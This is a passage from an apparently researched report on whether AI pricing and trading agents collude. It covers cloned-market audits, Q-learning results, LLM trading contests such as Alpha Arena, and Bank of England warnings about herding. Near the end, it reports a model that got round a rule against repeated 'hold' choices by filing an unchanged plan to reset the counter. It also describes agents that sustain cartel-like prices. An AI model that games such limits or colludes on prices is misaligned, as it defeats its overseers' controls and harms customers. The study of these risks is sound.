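Poor play can't explain all of the apparent collusion. The DeepSeek model in Keppo and colleagues' study came within 1% of the best price when it sold alone, without seeing the demand formula. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 of Fish and colleagues' later tests without a competitor. In the Cournot market, GPT-4 chose nearly the right investment even while restricting its output against another GPT-4, which suggests it understood at least part of the problem.

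*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* also argues that the low output was deliberate, because firms that switched to best responses would have reached the equilibrium in about three steps from every situation that arose in the two-firm runs. This shows that a program that knows the profit formula could easily have reached the equilibrium. The LLM agents, however, had to learn from results, which is harder when a rival keeps changing its output than when the rival's output is fixed. The best-response program did change its output, but always in a direction that led back to the equilibrium.

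The behavior of four Claude Haiku sellers partly fits both explanations. Their profits were near the monopoly level in 17 of 20 runs, and they often described their prices as cooperative. But they also opened at the same price every time, lowered it for 10 to 15 rounds and then almost stopped reacting. This pattern would produce near-monopoly profits without any plan to punish anyone if the price happened to stop near the monopoly level.

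Customers pay the same high price whatever the agents' reasoning, which is why Keppo and colleagues focus on prices. For a rival, the difference in reasoning is worth a lot of money. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of $3.00, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had reason to leave. Each earned about $3.40 a round per 100 customers, but any one of them could have earned about $54 in a round by cutting its price to $1.80.

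## Tests of whether trading agents enforce collusion

If no firm in a market cuts its price, the market's records contain no evidence of how the others would have responded to a cut. Trading records have the same gap when no trader cheats on a cartel by ordering more than its share. The first attempts to fill this gap used Q-learning programs, which are far simpler than language models and leave no written notes to interpret.

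### How Q-learning traders come to hold back

Dou and colleagues put Q-learning programs in the place of the informed traders in their version of Kyle's market. Each program distinguishes situations by the last price, the asset's last value and its new value. After each period, it corrects its estimate for the order it just placed:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,[\,\pi + \gamma \max Q' - Q\,].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program just made, $\max Q'$ is the highest estimate in the new situation, $\gamma$ is the weight on future profits, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new result. The program sometimes tries a random order, but less often over time. It has no information about who else is trading.

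The programs still earned more than they would have under competition. With little noise trading and many inattentive investors, they did so through price triggers. Early on, everyone trades at random, and aggressive orders earn the most. As random orders become rarer, the programs all trade aggressively against one another, and their profit estimates for aggressive orders fall to the competitive level. Through occasional random orders, they then learn that caution earns more when the last price moved only moderately with the asset's value. They become cautious in that situation, so prices keep moving moderately and they stay cautious. After a large price move, aggressive orders still have the highest estimates, so everyone places them. A trader who pushes the price too far therefore sets off a period of intense competition, although nobody designed this response as a threat.

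When there is a lot of noise, the programs trade cautiously because of the learning bias described earlier. Suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.15, the program gives no weight to future profits, and it correctly estimates that an aggressive order earns 0.30 on average and a cautious one 0.26. If noise traders buy alongside it, the price jumps and the aggressive order may lose 0.50. That loss would lower its estimate for aggressive orders to 0.30 + 0.15 × (−0.50 − 0.30) = 0.18, and the program would switch to cautious orders. Once it has stopped placing random orders, it may never switch back. A lucky gain of 1.10 would raise the estimate to 0.42, but the program would keep placing aggressive orders, and ordinary results would soon correct the estimate.

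*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the agents' profits were above the competitive level at low and high noise, but not in between. Goldstein and his colleagues call the price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the market becomes less liquid and prices reveal less about the asset's value. Goldstein argues that regulators would miss both because they look for evidence of communication or intent.

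In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper's abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". He has a point about the learning bias, since a program that underrates an order isn't cooperating with anyone. His objection is weaker for the price trigger, because each trader's restraint there depends on how the others would react if it stopped holding back.

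### Why an outcome score cannot show collusion

Most studies of algorithmic collusion report a collusion index. For Kyle's market, Tran and Yu calculate it from the traders' combined intensity $B$:

$$\Delta = \frac{B-B^N}{B^C-B^N},$$

where $B^N$ is the competitive total (1.41 for two traders) and $B^C$ the cartel's (1.06). The index locates an outcome between those two points, but a cartel is defined by what would happen if a member cheated.

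Two traders can score exactly 1 without trying to cooperate. Suppose each assumes the other will trade with an intensity of 1.06, as if it were alone in the market. The best response is 0.53, which is also a cartel member's share. Both assumptions are wrong, and each trader could earn more by trading more intensely.

Observed prices aren't enough to show that agents punish their rivals either. Fish and colleagues' evidence for punishment was that GPT-4 agents charged slightly less after their rival had charged less. Tran and Yu ran the same protocol with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it that only the current period counted. A seller with that goal has no reason to punish a rival, but the model's prices followed its rival's twice as strongly as GPT-4's had.

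### Cloning a market and making one agent cheat

Tran and Yu's audit measures how a rival responds to cheating. They pause a running market, copy it together with every agent's history and notes, and force one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period. Both versions then continue with the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's behaviour is its response to the cheating.

In their pricing example, two sellers each charge $1.81, and in the copy one of them cheats by charging $1.63. A rival that matches the cut charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy and $1.81 in the same period of the original, which counts as a response of 1. The table uses the demand formula from the previous section to calculate what the cheating seller earns per 100 customers if it returns to $1.81 after one period. The last column discounts the second period by 5%.

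| Rival's reaction in the next period | Cheat's profit, period of the cut | Cheat's profit, next period | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stays at $1.81) | $36.75 | $32.82 | +$3.92 |
| Follows 43% of the cut | $36.75 | $28.64 | −$0.05 |
| Matches the cut | $36.75 | $23.00 | −$5.41 |

Without the cut, the seller would have earned $32.82 in both periods.

The table includes the middle row because a seller that cares only about current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. Its best price is about $1.62 when the rival charges $1.81 and about $1.54 when the rival charges $1.63, so it responds to an 18-cent cut with a cut of about 8 cents. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it exceeds this amount. In trading, the asset's value is new each period, so a rival interested only in current profit has no reason to respond, and the threshold is zero.

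Three further checks guard against misreading the result:

- Placebos are agents that can't collude, such as a lone trader or one told that only the current period matters. If they produce the same outcome, collusion can't be the explanation.
- Changes of scale multiply the currency by ten or alter the amount of noise trading. Every equilibrium, whether competitive or collusive, keeps its index under such a change, so an index that moves is a sign of a fixed rule.
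- Known punishers test whether the audit can find punishment when it exists.

Traders instructed to punish cheating did so when they could see their rival's orders. Tran and Yu told each trader in a pair to order 0.35 times the asset's value, a trading intensity of 0.35, and to retaliate if its partner clearly ordered more. After one trader was forced to cheat, its rival's intensity rose by 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and by 0.58 for GPT-5.4-nano. When Qwen3-8B's traders saw only the total of all orders, the response shrank to 0.06, too small to tell from zero. Noise kept triggering the retaliation rule, so their combined intensity averaged 0.97 instead of the agreed 0.70.

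### Q-learning programs under the audit

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning sellers learn to charge high prices and sustain them by punishing deviations, according to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Tran and Yu confirmed this in an audit. After one seller cut its price, its rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the first cut lost money.

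When a rival *raised* its price, these sellers also cut theirs, by about 1.3 times the rise. They seem to react to any departure from the usual pattern, which deters undercutting but isn't a specific response to it. The deep-learning seller in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) generally raised its price after a rival did, which is closer to what a person would do.

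Such programs need a lot of practice. Tran and Yu's sellers had 2.5 million periods, or almost 7,000 years at one price a day. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that the programs can't learn to collude while their rivals are still experimenting, because a rival that sets prices at random doesn't punish anything.

In trading, the same kind of program limited its trades without any threat of punishment. The collusion index averaged 0.86 across 600 markets, but when one program was forced to cheat, its rivals didn't react, and cheating gained it 23% of a period's competitive profit. Programs that ignored the future, and so couldn't be deterred by punishment, traded even less, with an index of 1.24.

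The learning bias accounts for this. A Q-learning program with no rival and no weight on the future still traded too little, by about $0.91\sqrt{\alpha}$, which at $\alpha = 0.15$ is 0.35 below an optimum of 1. When Tran and Yu had the programs also update their estimates for orders they hadn't placed, the index fell to −0.10, close to the competitive level. These markets had no inattentive investors, so Dou and colleagues' theory also rules out price triggers in them.

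The evidence for triggers at low noise is weaker than the evidence for the learning bias. In the low-noise market that Dou and colleagues used, rivals traded harder after a trader cheated, while programs that ignored the future didn't, as the trigger explanation predicts. But the response was significant in only three of five runs, and the cheating trader still gained about 1% of a period's competitive profit. Rivals that punish only large or repeated cheating would produce similar results in a test of one modest deviation.

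### What training teaches a language model

Tran and Yu also trained small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. It runs eight sessions with identical random draws and reinforces the answers that earned more than the group's average. What the model learned depended on its training partner.

In self-play on the trading market, the model came to order exactly the asset's value, which appears in its prompt. When noise traders were twice as active as usual, this gave a collusion index of 1.18 and profits 1.15 times the competitive level, as high as a cartel's. But the rival did not respond to cheating at all, and the model placed the same order when it traded alone, where the best order is twice as large. With ordinary noise trading, the same habit gave an index of −1.62, which is far more aggressive than competition, and only 30% of the competitive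 profit.

Training couldn't break the habit because once all eight sessions in a group contain the same orders, none is better than the average, and the method has nothing to reinforce. Agents that different owners train separately from the same base model could end up with the same habit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure* makes the related point that markets can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, which may not hold for learners that share a model or data.

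In self-play on the pricing market, the model learned to charge its cost plus 50 cents, close to the competitive markup of 47 cents. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and demand by ten, it still added 50 cents, although the competitive markup was now $4.73.

Training against a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the model's last price, taught the model to keep prices high. A price cut against such a partner wins customers for one period and then loses more than it gained. Two copies of the trained model both charged $2.00, slightly above the monopoly price, and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither copy responded when the other cut its price by 10%, and the cut gained 39% of a period's competitive profit. In all three training runs, the model learned to avoid price cuts that would be punished, but not to punish the other seller's cuts.

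The last partner charged the monopoly price in about half the periods and cheated in the rest, charging 10% to 25% less. A price war, meaning a price at least 10 cents below both the competitive price and the partner's price, would stop the cheating for ten periods. Fighting a price war cost 27% of a period's competitive profit, but over a training episode it earned about 5% more than matching the partner's cuts.

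None of the nine runs learned the price war. They learned to copy the cheat's last price, which paid off at once. Two copies of the resulting model then met each other:

| What the two copies did | Runs (of 9) | Gain from a 10% cut, in periods of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|
| Charged about $2.00, and a cut lost money | 4 | −0.06 to −0.18 |
| Charged about $2.00, and a cut made money | 3 | +0.08 to +0.35 |
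| Undercut each other to about cost or below | 2 | – |

In the four runs where cutting the price lost money, the copies sustained a cartel, although their training had rewarded them only for coping with a cheat. They charged the same $2.00 as the copies trained on tit-for-tat and earned almost the same profit, so no one could have distinguished the two kinds of pair by price or profit. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, the audit correctly identified which would retaliate.

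This enforcement is weak. Because $2.00 is above the monopoly price, a cut of 5% or less generally raises the cheating agent's profit even if the rival matches it, while a 20% cut lowers it. The count of four also depends partly on how many periods the audit covers. If two copies take turns pricing 10% lower forever, the one that cut first loses 0.18 of a period's profit at a discount factor of 0.95, but it gains 0.20 over the nine periods that the audit covers. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the share that enforce is 14% to 79%.

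The models didn't learn to respond to a cheat with a price war because they hardly ever tried it. In each run, they tried it between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. Larger models also rarely tried it. Four untrained Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters started a price war twice in 31,543 responses. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the response in 49 of 50 runs, but with thirty times as much experience.

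Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war and rewarded the model as if it had chosen that answer. The model learned to use price wars in all four runs. In three of them, the copies later did so only in circumstances like those in training, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. At $2.00, the price they settled on, they responded to a 10% cut only by matching it for one period, and the cut was profitable.

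The trained models also copied numbers from their prompts. When the researchers added a reference price of $1.34 to the prompt, sixteen of nineteen trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly that price at least 97% of the time. A rival that could get a number into such an agent's prompt might be able to set the agent's price.

### Models that only read a prompt

Thirteen models played without any training in the market, and their outcome scores were often misleading. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, barely adjusted its orders to the amount of noise trading. A lone trader should order four times as much when there is four times as much noise to hide in, but Qwen3-8B raised its intensity only from 0.66 to 0.82. If two traders always order $b$ times the asset's value, and $s$ is the amount of noise relative to the variation in value, their index is

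$$\Delta = 4\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,b}{s}\right).$$

| Amount of noise trading ($s$) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with $b = 0.88$ | −6.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Two Qwen3-8B traders | −5.10 | −1.16 | +1.37 |

The results looked like a cartel in the noisiest market and intense competition in the quietest, so testing either market alone would have been misleading. Mistral-7B, another open model, had a nearly perfect cartel score of 1.07 at $s = 1$ even though it lost almost four times what a competitive trader earns.

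GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning on, did scale its orders with the noise. It scored 1.21 in quiet markets and 1.39 in noisy ones. But it traded about half its solo quantity whether it had one rival or two, and it didn't respond to forced cheating. It seems to have followed a rule of thumb for sharing a market, which happens to resemble a cartel when there are two traders.

GPT-5.5 came closest to textbook play. Its collusion index was 0.04 in the quiet market and 0.01 in the noisy one, and a forced best response gained nothing because the agent was already playing it. Its profit index, which applies the same scale to profits, was −0.78. This corresponds to a profit shortfall of only about 10%, because a cartel earns just 12.5% more than competing traders do. Luck can easily explain the shortfall, which had a margin of 17 percentage points either way over ten short sessions. GPT-5.5 also earned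 9% less than the optimum when it traded alone, although it placed the optimal order every time.

No trader punished cheating unless the researchers told it to. Of 140 tests on uninstructed traders, including those trained by reinforcement learning, two showed a significant response, and chance alone would produce about three. Letting Qwen3-8B traders exchange messages didn't help them, and they lost heavily. About four fifths of their messages proposed acting together, but the most common proposal was to trade more, the opposite of what a cartel needs.

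In pricing, the exception was GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort under Fish and colleagues' protocol. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched 37% of it. It reached stable, cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, though its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. In one of these two sessions, both sellers charged $1.81, and one agent wrote in its plan of "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium".

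Tran and Yu rebuilt that session with the same prices, history and plans, but changed one sentence of the prompt so that only current profit counted. The rival then followed only 40% of each cut. So the written plan alone didn't produce the retaliation, and the agent carried it out only when future profit also counted. This is the best evidence so far that a prompted language model can enforce high prices, although it comes from a single session with four forced cuts.

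Mentioning retaliation poorly predicted whether a model would retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and the open models in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

### Stable, exploitable or collusive

The gain from cheating distinguishes the possible outcomes better than the index. If cheating gains nothing and the rival wouldn't react, play is stable. If cheating is profitable, the agent that doesn't cheat is exploitable. If cheating loses money because the rival retaliates, the outcome is collusive. The table applies this to the main cases, with gains expressed as a number of periods of competitive profit. In pricing, a rival that cares only about current profit has a response of about 0.4.

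| Agents | Market | Outcome index | Rival's response | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted | Trading, double noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Stable |
| Qwen3-1.7B, self-play | Trading, double noise | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.02 | Stable |
| Q-learning programs | Trading | 0.86 | 0.00 | +0.23 | Exploitable |
| Qwen3-0.6B, self-play | Trading, double noise | 1.18 | 0.00 | +0.24 | Exploitable |
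| Qwen3-8B, prompted | Trading, double noise | 1.37 | 0.00 | +0.62 | Exploitable |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on tit-for-tat | Pricing | 1.17 | 0.00 | +0.39 | Exploitable |
| Q-learning programs | Pricing | 0.73 | 1.30 | −0.87 | Collusive |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on a cheat (4 of 9 runs) | Pricing | 1.17 | 1.00 | −0.06 to −0.18 | Collusive |
| GPT-5.2, prompted (2 of 8 sessions) | Pricing | 0.75 and 0.88 | 1.00 | −0.28 and −0.41 | Collusive |

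All the cases of collusion are in pricing. One likely reason is that sellers see each other's prices, while traders usually see only the total of all orders. Uninstructed LLM traders that could see each other's orders didn't retaliate either, but they were earning no more than competitive profits, so they had no collusion to enforce.

The table provides little evidence about cycling, because a single forced deviation shows a reaction over a few periods, not a slow rotation of strategies. In two sessions, GPT-5.2's prices were still falling at the end.

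The trained models were also small, between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trained for about 100,000 periods. Nearly all the markets had two traders. The main LLM trading runs kept the price impact fixed. When Tran and Yu let the price impact adjust, Qwen3-8B's index still swung from −4.67 to +1.08 as noise increased. They audited GPT-5.5 only in trading, at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5.2 only in pricing. None of the agents had tools. The results are therefore strong evidence that outcome scores mislead, but they don't show much about what the most capable trading agents would do.

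### Speculators that plan ahead

The Q-learning programs described so far only react to past results. In a second project, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave them a planning module, which lets a program anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The market also contains trend followers, who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited money.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes planning speculators that learn to create bubbles together. When the asset's value rises, they all buy aggressively and push the price well past the new value. Trend followers buy in, the speculators sell to them, and the price falls back. The same scheme works in the other direction when the value falls. Collusion in a zero-sum market requires outsiders to profit from, and here they are the trend followers.

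Such a scheme is harder to sustain than a cartel that only trades less. If the speculators plan to sell tomorrow at 130, each would rather sell today at 129, before the others bring the price down, so the agreement is weakest when the bubble is largest. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a defector. Dou reports that when trend following was strong, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using "compounded price-trigger rules".

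LLM agents might well be on the losing side of this. Ouyang and Sui's agents resembled the trend followers in this market, forecasting prices mostly from recent returns and writing about riding bubbles. It is less clear whether LLM agents could act as the speculators, since none of Tran and Yu's uninstructed traders sustained even the simpler kind of collusion.

Goldstein's account gives no results from forcing one planning speculator to sell early in a cloned market. That test would show whether the others retaliate or have just learned similar timing. If they have only learned similar timing, a newcomer could sell one period before them and take much of their profit.

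Goldstein argues that experiments like these are credible evidence about real markets because a program, unlike a human subject, has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. That removes one source of error, but a program's behaviour still depends on the market in which it learned. Qwen3-0.6B habitually placed orders exactly equal to the asset's value, which looked like a cartel in one simulated market and like reckless competition in another with half as much noise.

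## Observation: live trading contests and agents in real markets

Replaying past prices, such as those from March 2020, is a poor test of an LLM because its training data already covers what happened. Live contests avoid this problem. In October 2025 the AI startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade cryptocurrency contracts with no human help. Nof1 describes the contest, Alpha Arena, in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

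Every two or three minutes, each model received the latest prices, volumes and technical indicators for six coins, along with its own balance and open positions. It could open, hold or close a position. It chose the size of each position and the leverage, which multiplies both gains and losses. All six models had the same instructions and no access to news.

The first season ran for 17 days and ended on 3 November. The balances in the table come from the company's founder, Jay Azhang, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The last column lists habits the organisers noticed in test runs and early in the season.

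| Model | Final balance | Change | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% | Took the largest positions |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | Set its exit prices far from the entry price |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | Rarely bet on a fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | Traded most often |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | Held positions longest in test runs |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | Reported the least confidence |

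Together the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $42,300, a loss of 30%.

### Who took the other side

The contracts were perpetual futures, which follow the price of a coin but never expire. One side gains what the other loses. On 19 October Claude bought contracts on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 per coin. Almost 16 hours later the price reached Claude's target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically. Claude made about $1,844.

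An ordinary future has an expiry date that ties its price to the price of the underlying asset. A perpetual future relies on regular funding payments instead. Buyers pay sellers when the contract costs more than the coin, and sellers pay buyers when it costs less. At the rate in Claude's prompt, one payment on its bitcoin position came to about 86 cents. These payments also pass between traders, so gains and losses still add up to zero before exchange fees.

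The six models were therefore playing a zero-sum game against everyone on the exchange, so one model could gain without another losing. The missing $17,700 went partly to other traders and partly to the exchange.

Nof1 reports that fees dominated the results of early test runs, in which the models took small, quick profits that trading costs wiped out. Shortly before its bitcoin position closed, Claude held positions worth $91,200 on an account of $12,300, or 7.4 times the account's value. If the fee were 0.05% of each trade's value, opening and closing all of these positions would cost $91, about 0.7% of the account. An agent that did this once a day for 17 days would lose about 12% of its account even if its trades broke even before fees.

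### Why 17 days cannot separate skill from luck

Luck over a few weeks can be much larger than that. Suppose coin prices typically move 3% a day and an agent holds positions worth five times its account. The account then moves about 15% a day. Random daily moves partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of days, and over 17 days its standard deviation is

$$15\% \times \sqrt{17} \approx 62\%.$$

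Qwen's gain of 22% is about a third of one standard deviation. An agent with no skill would do at least that well in roughly a third of such contests, or roughly a quarter if gains and losses compound.

Real skill would also be very hard to detect. A trader with an excellent annual Sharpe ratio of 2 would on average finish a 17-day contest only $2\sqrt{17/365} \approx 0.43$ standard deviations ahead, and a trader with no skill would beat that a third of the time. Having six accounts doesn't make skill much easier to detect, because they traded the same six coins over the same days. AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025) reports that all six accounts dropped sharply on 29 October.

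The leaderboard also depended on the closing date. DeepSeek's account passed $23,000 on 27 October and finished a week later at less than half that. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency, and about 10% of the runs matched the best model's gain at that mid-contest peak. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so is $1-0.9^6$, or 47%. Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than random. That is right about their profits, but a moderately skilled trader's profits would also have been indistinguishable from chance.

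The models' habits are better evidence than their profits because each model made thousands of decisions. These habits also seem to last. In a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), Azhang said that in a second round Claude again preferred to bet on rising prices, Gemini was again willing to bet on falls, and Qwen again took large risks. To exploit a model, a rival would need its habits to last, but small changes to a prompt can also alter behaviour. When the organisers listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order despite clear labels, and misjudged the direction of the market.

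### Later contests

The second round, Season 1.5, ran for two weeks in late 2025. Eight models traded US technology stocks in four contests, and each model started each contest with $10,000. The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six finished in profit.

Four of the six winning accounts belonged to one model, Grok 4.20. It gained 12% on average, according to Azhang's post in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). The other 28 accounts therefore lost about 40% on average. If the six wins had been distributed at random among the 32 accounts, the chance of some model winning all four of its contests would have been about 1 in 300. But the four contests covered the same two weeks and similar shares, so a model that bet in the right direction in one probably did so in the others. The result is therefore only weak evidence of skill. Grok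 also traded far less than some rivals. In the contest where it did best, it made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

Alpha Arena is one of many such contests. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 and found that every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. With several models competing, one would often make a profit by luck, so the medians are more useful, and they suggest that most of these agents lose to the market. In May 2026 the company behind Alpha Arena was still preparing a second full season, in which models would be able to search the web, think for longer and take several steps before trading.

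Public contests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he followed had shown a lasting edge. He added that once such strategies start to work, their owners will have good reason to keep quiet. This silence biases the public record towards failure, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

### A market too large to react

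When Claude bought its 0.62 bitcoin, open bitcoin contracts on the exchange totalled about 25,459 bitcoin, according to the data in its prompt. Claude's share was about one part in 41,000, so no rival would have gained anything noticeable by learning to beat it.

The organisers published the agents' data and exit plans, including Claude's plan to give up on its trade if the price fell to $106,361. In a small market, a rival could sell heavily to push the price down to that level, then buy cheaply from Claude as it closed its position. On this exchange, moving the price that far would have cost much more than Claude's position was worth.

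The agents couldn't adapt in response to their rivals either, because their prompts contained their current positions and total return but no record of earlier decisions and results. Nof1 acknowledges that this limited their ability to learn from mistakes. One contest in Season 1.5 showed each agent how its rivals were doing. An agent that knows it is behind may take bigger risks, but it can do so without anticipating its rivals' trades or taking money from them.

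Live contests therefore test whether an agent can forecast prices well enough to cover its costs, against traders who compete hard with one another but ignore the agent. That is difficult, but it would not show whether the agent's strategy still works once rivals study it, because the agent is too small for them to bother. To test that, an agent has to trade enough to move the price, or trade in a market so thin that its regular counterparties notice its habits.

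### Prediction markets

Some prediction markets are thin enough for this, and they are zero-sum. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If one trader buys "yes" for 40 cents, another has in effect bought "no" for 60 cents, and one of them collects the whole dollar. People could also bet on Alpha Arena. On 31 October a contract that Grok would finish last cost 1 cent. Ross estimated the chance at 9% and spent a dollar on contracts that would have paid $100. Grok finished fifth, about $80 ahead of GPT-5.

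When bets on a prediction market are public, anyone can see how each account performs, but the number of bots among the profitable accounts is weak evidence about LLM agents. A bot is any program that trades automatically. If "yes" costs 47 cents and "no" costs 50, a few lines of ordinary code can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 without forecasting anything. The share of bots among profitable accounts also means little without their share among all accounts. If both are 30%, bots are no more likely than other accounts to be profitable. A good study would have to identify which accounts run on a language model and compare their combined profit, after fees, with everyone else's.

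### How far firms use agents

Contests involve a few thousand dollars per agent. The best figures on how financial firms use AI come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Of the 105 that answered the full set of questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

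The share of firms falls quickly as agents gain independence. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. These groups overlap, since one firm can run several kinds of agent. Business Quarter also gives the 80% as the share of firms with decision-support agents, whereas the law firms that summarised the survey apply it to agents of any kind.

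Trading is among the tasks that firms are least willing to hand over to agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to do tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, even counting planned uses. At hedge funds and banks, LLMs read news and draft memos, but people usually approve trades made with real money.

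The survey covers only the firms that took part, which may differ from the rest of the sector, and it gives small and large firms equal weight. It also leaves out individuals who trade on their own account. The company behind Alpha Arena earns its money from a system that lets such traders build AI agents for their own strategies, so autonomous LLM trading could spread among individuals while staying rare in regulated firms.

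### Agents that all react alike

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the whole UK financial system. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, had already warned in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, or make market swings worse.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, focused on the second danger in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in Portugal on 29 June 2026 (Breeden, 2026). She warned that agents responding in the same way to the same signal at the same moment could cause a "market meltdown" (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). This could happen even if each agent were behaving sensibly on its own terms.

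This is herding, and a short calculation explains why it matters. Suppose 100 agents each buy or sell one unit. If any two agents' choices have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their combined order is

$$\sqrt{100 + 100 \times 99 \times \rho}.$$

The combined order is typically 10 units when agents choose independently ($\rho = 0$), because most orders cancel. It rises to 33 units at a correlation of only 0.1 and to 100 when all agents make the same choice. Since a larger combined order moves the price further, even mild similarity makes the market more volatile.

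The price move can then set off more trading. If a 1% fall leads agents to sell enough to push the price down another 0.5%, and each further fall has the same proportional effect, the total fall is $1\%/(1-0.5) = 2\%$. If the second fall is 0.9%, the total is 10%. The total is larger when agents resemble one another, because more of them sell at each step.

Whether LLM agents herd depends on how many of them run on the same model. The contests are mildly reassuring, because models from different companies made very different trades when given identical prompts. But in simulated markets, groups of agents that all ran the same model nearly always produced the same outcome. In the Bank's survey, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported. If the 100 agents were split equally among three models, and agents chose identically within each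 group but independently between groups, their combined order would have a standard deviation of about 58. That is lower than the 100 for identical agents but nearly six times the figure for independent agents.

This may overstate the danger, because two firms can build different agents from the same model. Live tests on stocks and cryptocurrencies combined four agent designs with five models. The designs ranged from aggressive to cautious, and changing the model made less difference than changing the design. Firms that buy the same finished agent, with the same instructions and data, would get no variety from either the design or the model.

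### Herding, collusion and cycling

Herding can look like collusion in trading records because both involve several agents making similar trades at the same time. A cartel's members gain at outsiders' expense, but agents in a herd usually hurt one another, because each sells at a price that the others have already pushed down. An agent that sells before the herd does better, and nobody punishes it. Forcing one agent to act differently in a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did to test for collusion, could therefore distinguish it from herding. The exception is a bubble, in which an agent that leaves the herd too early earns less until the price turns.

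Cycling and herding have different causes. In a cycle, traders change strategy in response to a rival's last change, so their strategies would keep changing even without news, whereas herding needs a shared signal. A herd that sells every time prices fall keeps the same strategy, which makes it exploitable, because a trader who knows the trigger can sell first and buy back afterwards.

Hall returned to the subject in a speech published on 11 November 2026, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning traders' willingness to take the other side of orders at a reasonable price (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Tran and Yu's audits give little support to the worry about collusion among today's LLM traders, though speculators that plan ahead may be a greater risk. Even without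 collusion, liquidity could disappear if the agents that normally quote prices all withdraw on the same warning sign just when others need to sell.

### How large the Bank thinks the risk is

The Bank of England has sounded less worried about current risks than future ones. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, and named herding as one possibility to watch (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected this in April 2026, and the Bank said it was running simulations to test for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

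In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited. It asked for safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. It also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

The committee was more concerned about control, writing in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. Alpha Arena's organisers met a small version of this problem in one test, when they barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model filed a new trading plan with no substantive changes, which reset the count, and went back to holding.

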